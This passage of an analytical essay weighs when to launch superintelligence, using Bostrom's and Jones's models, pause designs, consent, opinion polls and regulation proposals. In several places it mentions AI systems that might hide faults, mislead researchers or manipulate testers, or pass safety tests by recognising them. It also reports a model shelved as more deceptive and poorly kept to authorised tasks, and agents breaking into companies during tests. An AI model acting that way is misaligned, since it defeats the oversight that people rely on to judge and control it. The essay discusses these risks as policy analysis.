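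Spending nothing is best when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test is that some spending is worthwhile when

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

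Because nobody knows the correct values, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The average was 8.1%. These results include only the interests of people now alive. When he also included an equal number of future people, the best amount was at least 1% in 84% of the simulations.

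One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. The case for spending that much is strongest if researchers know how to turn the money into safety, and this is the part of the model with the least evidence. On average, the simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would remove about half of the avoidable risk, but no one has measured how much safer any amount of research makes AI. There may also be too few trained researchers to use that much money well at first. A government could start with a smaller programme and expand it if the results were good.

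The argument for spending requires only that the risk is not tiny and that some of the spending reduces it. It holds even if AI doesn't end ageing and people don't care about distant generations. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 97% and someone who accepts Jones's 4.9% would both gain from lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67%, because in both models a launch is worth more if it is less likely to kill everyone.

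## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Waiting to launch superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. The best time to launch depends mainly on how fast safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's basic timing model uses the same lifespans as the calculation that gave a break-even risk of 97%, so the yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. P is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and k is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces P.

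Suppose people consider waiting one more year. During that year a share m₀ of them die, and each of these people loses a chance of 1 − P of a very long life. The others gain, because the risk of the launch falls by about k × P. People also get to live through the year itself, which is worth m₁, or 1/1,400, of a 1,400-year life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the loss:

kP + m₁ > m₀(1 − P)

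Rearranging this gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

A risk that starts at P₀ takes ln(P₀/P*)/k years to fall to P*. If P₀ is already below P*, people should launch at once. Bostrom derives the same rule by finding the launch date that gives people the most years of life on average. He states progress as a yearly percentage, and a 10% yearly fall in risk means k is about 0.105.

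The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Rate of safety progress (k) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | None |
| 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years |

The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes at a middling rate of progress of about 0.08. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little. At a rate of 0.02, one more year lowers the risk by only one percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived the launch. When progress is very fast, researchers remove most of the danger within a few years, so the wait is short. At middling rates, each year brings a worthwhile improvement, but the work takes a long time.

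How long to wait depends as much on the starting risk as on the rate of progress. Bostrom finds that if the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch at once when it starts at 5%, wait eight months when it starts at 20%, and almost 16 years when it starts at 99%.

These waits are probably too short, because the model exaggerates how many people die in the early years. A constant 2.5% yearly chance of death gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, since most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. When k is 0.1, using a death rate of 0.8% in the same formula increases the wait from 9.5 years to about 20. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between those two figures.

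### Impatience and better lives

Bostrom then adds the adjustments he uses for the choice between launching AI now and never launching it. The table shows how they change how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by 10% a year.

| How people value the future | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
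| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, and longer lives add proportionally less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future favors a later launch because it reduces the value of the later centuries, which are the main reason to hurry. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting also favors an earlier launch, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, discounting makes the best launch date earlier overall.

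Some of the waits are so long that they amount to refusing to launch. With a 3% discount rate, a starting risk of 50% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. The model ignores ageing, so it predicts that about 3% of people now alive would still be living then. In reality almost none would be, so people who cared only about themselves would have no reason to want the launch.

A change in the death rate would also change how long it is worth waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as now die in just under ten years, because the death rate would stay at its present level for five years and be a tenth of that for the other 45. He also thinks AI that falls just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by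 helping people make weapons or by provoking a war, which would make a long wait at that stage more harmful. He considers such a rise in danger more likely than a sudden fall in deaths, since new medicines need long trials.

### A pause near the end

The simple model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after engineers have built an AGI system and before they deploy it widely. Until the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones and guess which of their methods will still work on AGI. Once they have it, they can test it in confinement, look for ways it might fail and use it to help with the research.

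He divides the time after AGI becomes available into stages. For a few weeks or months, safety improves very rapidly. It continues to improve fast for about a year. Progress then slows for several years as researchers run out of easier problems. After that, only fundamental research remains, and progress becomes very slow. In most of the cases he examines, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

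A simplified example shows why. Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, then falls exponentially at a rate of 2 a year for six months and 0.05 a year after that. After six months it is about 7.4%. Under the rule, it is worth waiting during the fast stage until the risk reaches 1.2%. Once progress slows, that threshold rises to 32%. The risk is already below this, so the best pause lasts exactly six months. About 31 million people would die during that time, but the risk would fall by 12.6 percentage points, which is equivalent to about a billion lives.

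Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely. In some of his cases, speeding up the early work is best because it brings forward the period in which safety research is most productive. In one case where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

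Companies already have strong reasons to move quickly, but competition makes it hard for them to take the pause that this advice also calls for. In the example above, reaching AGI a year sooner would save at most 0.8% of the world's population, while skipping the six-month pause would lower everyone's chance of survival by about 12 percentage points. Hurrying would therefore do more harm than good if it reduced the chance of a pause by more than about six percentage points. It could easily do so if it intensified a race between companies or countries.

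The case for a brief pause also assumes that safety research would advance quickly once researchers had a very capable system to study. Researchers do learn more from a real system than from guessing about one, but such a system might hide its faults or mislead researchers when helping them inspect it. If the rapid progress did not happen, a brief pause would achieve little.

### Waiting for test results

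The models so far assume that people know the risk. In another model, Bostrom supposes that they consider risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, so their average estimate is 50%. They can test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The probability that the system fails a test equals the risk.

If a system passes one such test, the average estimate of its risk falls from 50% to about 20%, and if it fails, the estimate rises to about 80%. The tests usually expose very dangerous systems, but they don't distinguish well between fairly safe ones, because a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten.

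When tests are available, people should launch soon if the system keeps passing them and wait longer if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's cases, this policy leads to a launch within a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous. He notes that the tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

Tests are also useful only if dangerous systems fail them. The model assumes that a system with a 95% risk fails 95% of the time, but a system that recognised when people were testing it might pass almost every test. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

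### When future generations count

All these waits are calculated on the assumption that only people now alive matter. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live. He cautiously estimated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of about a hundred trillion human lives. This might seem to imply that people should develop technology as fast as possible.

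Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that time, while extinction would lose all of it.

The ten-million-year figure compares two losses and is no guide to how long people should actually wait. Humanity faces other dangers while it waits, and it would almost certainly not survive ten million years at a risk of even 0.1% a year. A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites, takes these dangers into account. In Binder's model, people should launch when the chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, only as fast as the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that yearly risk is h and the risk of the launch falls at rate k, the rule becomes

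P* = h / (h + k)

This is almost the same formula as before, with humanity's risk of extinction in place of each person's risk of death. Since h is much smaller than m₀, the wait is much longer. With a k of 0.1, a starting risk of 50%, and an h of 0.1% a year (close to Ord's estimate for all dangers other than AI), people should wait 39 years, until the risk is about 1%. The version that counts only people now alive gave a wait of 9.5 years and a 19% risk at launch.

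Binder was surprised that humanity might reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent. He also warned that some governments would accept more than humanity should. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, and so would launch AI at a risk of about 9%. A discovery that made AI safer could then bring forward a launch that the rest of the world would prefer to delay.

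### Adopting a risky technology slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models gradual adoption instead of a single launch. In the model, a new technology makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster, and some of the industries that had adopted it could not return to the old technology if that happened. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

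Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the possible harm is proportional to the gain in productivity, people should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, larger benefits usually justify an earlier launch. The results differ mainly because nobody in Acemoglu and Lensman's model dies while society waits, so a delay only reduces income. Their result suits AI that mainly makes people richer, and Bostrom's suits AI that would cure ageing.

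In a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model of growth and extinction. Jones assumed that the economy stops growing when people switch AI off. Houlden instead let it grow by 2% a year without AI, which makes AI less necessary. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, this change reduced the optimal number of years to run AI from 37 to 15.

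Houlden then tested a six-month pause before using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The pause lowered the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It was worthwhile only if extra wealth kept much of its value as people got richer, and either people cared a lot about the future or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. At best, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3.3%, and when it was not worthwhile, the loss was typically around 0.4%.

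When Houlden let the length of the pause vary, his original results favoured no pause in most cases. In August 2025 he added a correction because his program had sometimes returned a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected results, a pause was best in some cases where the original table had shown none. Houlden also cautioned that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it.

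### How a pause can fail

Bostrom models the launch date as something people can choose, but he stresses that no one has such control. He also lists many ways a real pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause came too early and nothing bad happened, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. A reader of the paper objected that this was a reasonable worry about a pause in 2023 but a much weaker one in 2026, when AI is far more capable. Bostrom's models only partly support the objection, since they favour a pause once AGI exists, and AI in 2026 still makes poor decisions in research.

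Development might also continue elsewhere. Companies could move to countries with weaker rules, or governments could exempt military projects. The work would then be more secret and more focused on weapons, and perhaps less careful. If countries agreed on a pause, some might cheat, or accuse others of cheating.

Another danger is that chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause. Suppose the computing power a company can buy for a given sum doubles every two years. After a six-year pause, a company could immediately train a model with eight times as much computing power for the same money. AI would then improve in one large jump, and people would have no chance to learn from the systems in between. A pause that also limited chip production and research into algorithms would reduce this problem but require much more control over companies and scientists.

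Finally, a pause might never end, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. Bostrom also worries that the organisation that enforced a worldwide pause could become tyrannical. Making a pause strong enough to discourage cheating may also make it last too long.

Bostrom lists possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. Continued development carries some of the same dangers, including military secrecy and rivalry between countries. He accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for instance by persuading governments to pay for more safety research.

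Bostrom finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which a company that is ahead of its competitors uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, so the pause could not last long. A government could impose a longer one through a ban or by allowing AGI only when it meets safety standards, though he expects such standards to be hard to write. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

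### Whether anyone could stop

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others soon will. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, since AI is enormously valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

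Game theory supports part of this argument. Investors who are unsure about a costly and irreversible project usually do better to wait and learn more. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are instead speeding up investment in AI, while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will develop advanced AI first.

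Suppose two countries could each launch advanced AI today at a risk of 20%, or wait two years until the risk has fallen to 10%. Both would prefer that everyone waited. But if one expects the other to launch next year, waiting would leave it facing nearly the same danger, with its rival in control of the technology. Both may therefore launch at 20%. Better arguments for patience would not help either country unless it could also check what the other was doing.

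Amodei proposed a modest slowdown. He argued that if democracies denied authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines that make them, those countries would fall a few years behind. Democracies could then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. This proposal is in tension with his claim that no mechanism exists to enforce an agreement. If chips are scarce enough for export controls to delay a country by years, control over chips might also help to enforce an agreement. An agreement would still be harder to achieve than export controls, because countries would have to accept inspections and believe the results.

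In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later. This criticism is strong because someone who thinks a pause is impossible now could still want governments to learn how to monitor data centres, in case the danger becomes clearer. Such preparation would be a small burden compared with a pause, and without it a later pause might be impossible.

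Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said people should assume they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had enough evidence against it. In his 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. His reasons were that premature rules can backfire and that sceptics might be right. However, if the clearest evidence of danger is a catastrophe, people who wait for that evidence will act too late.

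Amodei later moved closer to his critics' position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that he has called for coordination on "pacing the frontier", in which developers would agree to control how fast the most advanced AI improves. Such an agreement would still be far from a ban, but in calling for it he assumes that a coordinated slowdown is possible.

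### Delayed releases and common limits

A company can delay a model without any agreement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

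Bostrom's model implies that a developer should respond to bad test results in this way, and the case shows that a company under heavy competition will sometimes do so. The delay was also very short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had kept developing stronger systems while it held one back. Delaying a release protects the public from that model's faults, but it gives safety researchers little extra time before AI becomes more capable.

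Some of OpenAI's leaders now want to limit development itself. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). He worried that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human help.

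In November, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed a series of limits, with adequate safeguards required before each step. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

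Limits of this kind stay in place until researchers have met the condition, whereas a six-month pause ends on schedule even if they have learned nothing. The disadvantage is that companies have to agree on how to measure both capability and safety.

For capability, Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely words. In general, for N words to which the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

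perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

The part in square brackets is the model's loss. Lower loss means better predictions and usually comes with greater ability. Companies can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of text.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and wrote that people must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards.

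The last problem is especially bad for safety. Loss measures only the result of the first stage of training, so a company that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its models better at programming, science or hacking. Bengio blames reinforcement learning for some of the worst behaviour of AI agents. A limit on loss alone might therefore slow the safer stage of training and encourage the more dangerous one.

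Other measurements could track some of the changes that loss doesn't reflect. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work. It also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. A sudden rise in the share of research done by AI could be a sign to outsiders that development was speeding up, even if the loss had hardly changed.

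Safety is harder to measure than performance. Companies can calculate a model's loss to several decimal places, but they have no comparable measure of how well they understand its goals. If the tests for a safety milestone were too weak, a company could pass them in good faith and then build a more capable model that it could not control.

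## Who may decide to take the risk?

Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and heart surgery leaves out the patient's permission. A surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would lengthen the patient's life. The patient may be making a mistake, but it is his life, and he may care about things the surgeon has not considered. Similarly, a launch could wrong people who never agreed to it, even if its average outcome is good. Doctors operate without permission on unconscious patients who would otherwise die, but most adults can say what they want done about AI.

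### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. A new AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might endanger eight billion people, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. Another difference is that the driver asks the people he would endanger before taking the risk.

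The example is a little unfair because the taxi ride offers such a small benefit. If one passenger were having a heart attack, arriving five minutes sooner might save her life, and the passengers might disagree about whether to jump. But the driver would still have no right to decide for them.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the economist Nicholas Decker objects that people endanger others whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu, so imposing a risk cannot be wrong in itself. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. But people also share the risk from traffic fairly evenly, under rules that elected governments made and can change, whereas nobody has agreed to any such rules for superintelligence.

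People would also have to know which risk they were accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

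### Unanimity or a majority

In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. If the same rule applied to a technology that affects everyone, a single objector could stop it. Häggström acknowledges that such a rule would have prevented much of the progress that made people richer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that a weaker rule shouldn't be called "informed consent", because it takes away the individual's right to opt out.

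Häggström therefore retreats from the medical standard to a democratic one. In 2025 he asked for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he is more specific and wants the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of an elitist attitude for not mentioning consent. Bostrom does not mention it, but he was asking what would be good for people and said that his models did not by themselves support any policy.

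A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it would not mean that everyone had consented. If 60% of the world agreed to a launch, more than three billion people would still face the risk against their will or without a say. About 30% of the world's people are under 18 and would normally not be allowed to vote, although they have the most years to lose.

### Does a ban need consent too?

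People who will die without advanced AI can make a similar complaint about a ban. If a majority votes to wait, a dying woman who would have taken the risk loses her only chance of survival without her consent.

One reply is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. A surgeon who declines to try an untested operation does not wrong the patient. But a ban on advanced AI also stops other people from helping. It is more like a law that keeps a dying patient from taking an experimental drug, and many people think such laws are wrong.

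The drug, however, endangers only the patient who takes it, while a superintelligence would also endanger her neighbours. Her right to risk her own life does not entitle her to risk theirs. This is a good reason to deny her a right to have it launched, but her interests still count. Both a launch and a ban need a justification that takes account of the people who would lose by it.

There is still a case for requiring a larger majority to launch than to wait, because people who vote to wait can vote again the next year, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. However, a later vote doesn't help people who die during that year.

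### Who gains from an early launch

Population averages hide large differences between people. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have less time to wait, and that people whose lives are bad have less to lose. The table applies his basic timing rule to individuals, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Years a person can expect without AI | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
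|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | None |
| 10 | 50% | Less than a month |
| 40 (the average in the model) | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 60 | 14% | 13 years |

A healthy 20-year-old and an 80-year-old could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still want launch dates 13 years apart. That gap reflects only each person's interest in their own survival. An 80-year-old may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, but Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out, because young people also love their parents and grandparents.

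Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their lives are shorter. This gives them less reason to wait, so the best launch date becomes earlier if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend.

This conclusion depends on who counts as worst off. If it is whoever has lived the fewest years so far, the young have priority and the best wait becomes longer. Bostrom rejects that measure. In his example, two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose, which would let its recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely for having lived fewer years so far.

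The example is convincing, but Bostrom judges who is worst off by how people would fare without AI. If the launch failed, children would be the worst off, because they would have had the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could therefore still prefer to wait, if their main aim is to avoid the worst individual outcomes.

### Whether the poor should accept more risk

Jones similarly finds that the risk worth accepting falls as a person's consumption rises. In his model, the average American values a year of life at six years of consumption. When the risk-aversion parameter is 2, someone who consumes half as much values it at only 2.5 years, and someone who consumes twice as much values it at 13. If AI brings 10% growth a year, it is worth using for the poorer person as long as the yearly risk of extinction is below 4%. The limit is 1.7% for the average person and 0.8%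 for the richer one.

That result assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If AI raised the poorer person's consumption by only 2% a year, the highest risk worth accepting for them would fall from 4% to 0.8%, the same as for the richer person. Extinction would affect everyone, but there are good reasons to doubt that everyone would gain equally from AI. Many poor children still don't get the measles vaccine, even though it is cheap, and Amodei himself warns that powerful AI could bring very fast growth together with extreme inequality.

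### What developers stand to gain

Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch might receive unusual profits and glory, but he leaves this outside his paper. Häggström thinks this prospect helps explain why companies continue. He thinks their leaders are aware of the danger, since Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 25%. He suggests that they believe someone else would build the technology anyway, that their own company would do it better, and that they can solve alignment in time. He also cites commercial pressure. Häggström admits that guessing at other people's motives can be uncharitable.

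Developers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have a strong reason to be careful. But the employees of a 5,000-person company make up less than one in a million of the people at risk, while its owners could receive a large share of the profits. The threat of lawsuits discourages companies from polluting rivers, but it does little to discourage them from risking a disaster that would kill everyone who could sue. If competitors will continue anyway, a company that stops gives up all of its profit and reduces the danger only slightly.

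This is a reason not to let developers alone decide how large the risk is, just as a judge should not hear a case about a company in which she owns shares. It does not prove that developers have misjudged the risk.

### What people say they want

In September and October 2025, a polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), interviewers described "superhuman AI" as far better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks, and said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. Of the respondents, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it. Adding those who wanted to wait for proof that it was safe and controllable brings the total to 64%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman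 AI* (2025). Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because 16% were content to let companies develop it as fast as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16% had mixed views. Most respondents (58%) also thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superintelligence.

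The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much voters' choices depend on the alternatives they are offered. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a ban that covered only systems more powerful than existing ones, and only until research proved them safe.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
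| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

A campaigner could use one survey to report truthfully either that voters favour a ban by more than three to one or that they reject it by the same margin. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Most people seem to want strict conditions and care less about whether the policy is called a ban.

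Other polls had broadly similar results. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in Britain, 60% said they would ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 2025). In September 2026, a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The next month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

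Older and poorer people, who should want AI developed quickly according to Bostrom and Jones, are often the most cautious. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause was the second most popular policy among households with incomes below $50,000, but not among the top three for those with $100,000 or more.

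Bostrom acknowledges that people may have different beliefs about the risk, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. Any of these could explain the results. But if old people say they want to wait, someone who hurries on their behalf needs strong evidence that they are mistaken. Häggström calls such reasoning paternalism. He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey on the question.

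Consent also has to be informed, and people answering a poll may never have thought about the subject. In a 2025 survey, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation addressed this problem by giving 1,202 American adults briefings and the strongest arguments on each side before asking about policy proposals. Experts from both camps had checked the material. The polls of Americans and Britons cover countries with only about 5% of the world's people, so a worldwide version of this survey could come closer to meeting Häggström's standard.

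### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its survey alongside a petition, the Statement on Superintelligence, which it launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)). The petition calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

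The early signatories of the call for a prohibition included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

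The two conditions suit the problem because scientists can judge better than voters whether a system is safe, but have no special authority to accept a risk for everyone else. However, the statement does not specify who would decide when either condition had been met. Experts' estimates of the risk of extinction range from less than 0.01% to near certainty. A consensus could therefore take decades, during which many of the people who most need the benefits would die.

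### Companies, regulators and treaties

Companies now largely decide for themselves what to build. Even if all of them are careful, the more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge a dangerous system as safe. Suppose five companies can each launch a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one launches is 67%. The decision is then effectively made by the most optimistic company, a problem Bostrom and two colleagues have called the unilateralist's curse.

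A regulator could stop that company. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

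If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He accepts that stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Voters appear to like the general idea, preferring required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22% in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

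The comparison with aviation also has gaps. Passengers choose to fly, and investigators learn from each crash, which would be impossible after an extinction. American aviation rules also set a numerical limit by requiring engineers to show that a catastrophic failure is likely less than about once in a billion flight hours. Amodei does not specify how large a risk from AI would be unacceptable, which is the question people need a say in.

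Control over releases would also come too late for some dangers, since AI agents broke into real companies in 2026 during developers' own tests. Häggström adds that a sufficiently capable model might manipulate testers or hide its abilities from them. A regulator that relied on such tests could approve a dangerous model.

An American regulator would answer to about 4% of the world's people, though everyone would face the risk. Häggström therefore wants binding international agreements to come after American regulation. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the leading developers, but the two countries have only a little over a fifth of the world's population, and China's government did not win power in a free election.

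A broader treaty could forbid the launch of a superintelligence until governments representing two-thirds of humanity had approved it. The Paris climate agreement had a similar rule, taking effect only after at least 55 countries, with at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. A population threshold would be closer to the majority Häggström wants, though governments do not always represent their people. It would also let India and China, which together have about 35% of the world's population, block a launch that every other country wanted.

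## Does fear of AI slow the development of beneficial systems?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, yet more of them are using it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll called the pace too fast and 8% too slow. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults in a Pew Research Center survey that February also thought it was too fast. In the Pew survey, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the question may explain part of the rise.

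Worry does not automatically keep people away from AI, but fear could still slow its development through laws, local opposition, reduced investment, users' reluctance, or researchers' choices. Whether each of these does harm depends on which systems it delays. A year's delay might be beneficial for a dangerous general agent, but would lead to deaths if it held back a program that detects cancer. The evidence below is as of late 2026.

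| Route | What it slows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Little so far; most new American rules target the largest models | Individual cases |
| Local opposition | Beneficial and dangerous systems alike, because they share data centres | Counts of projects; the main complaints are about power, water and land |
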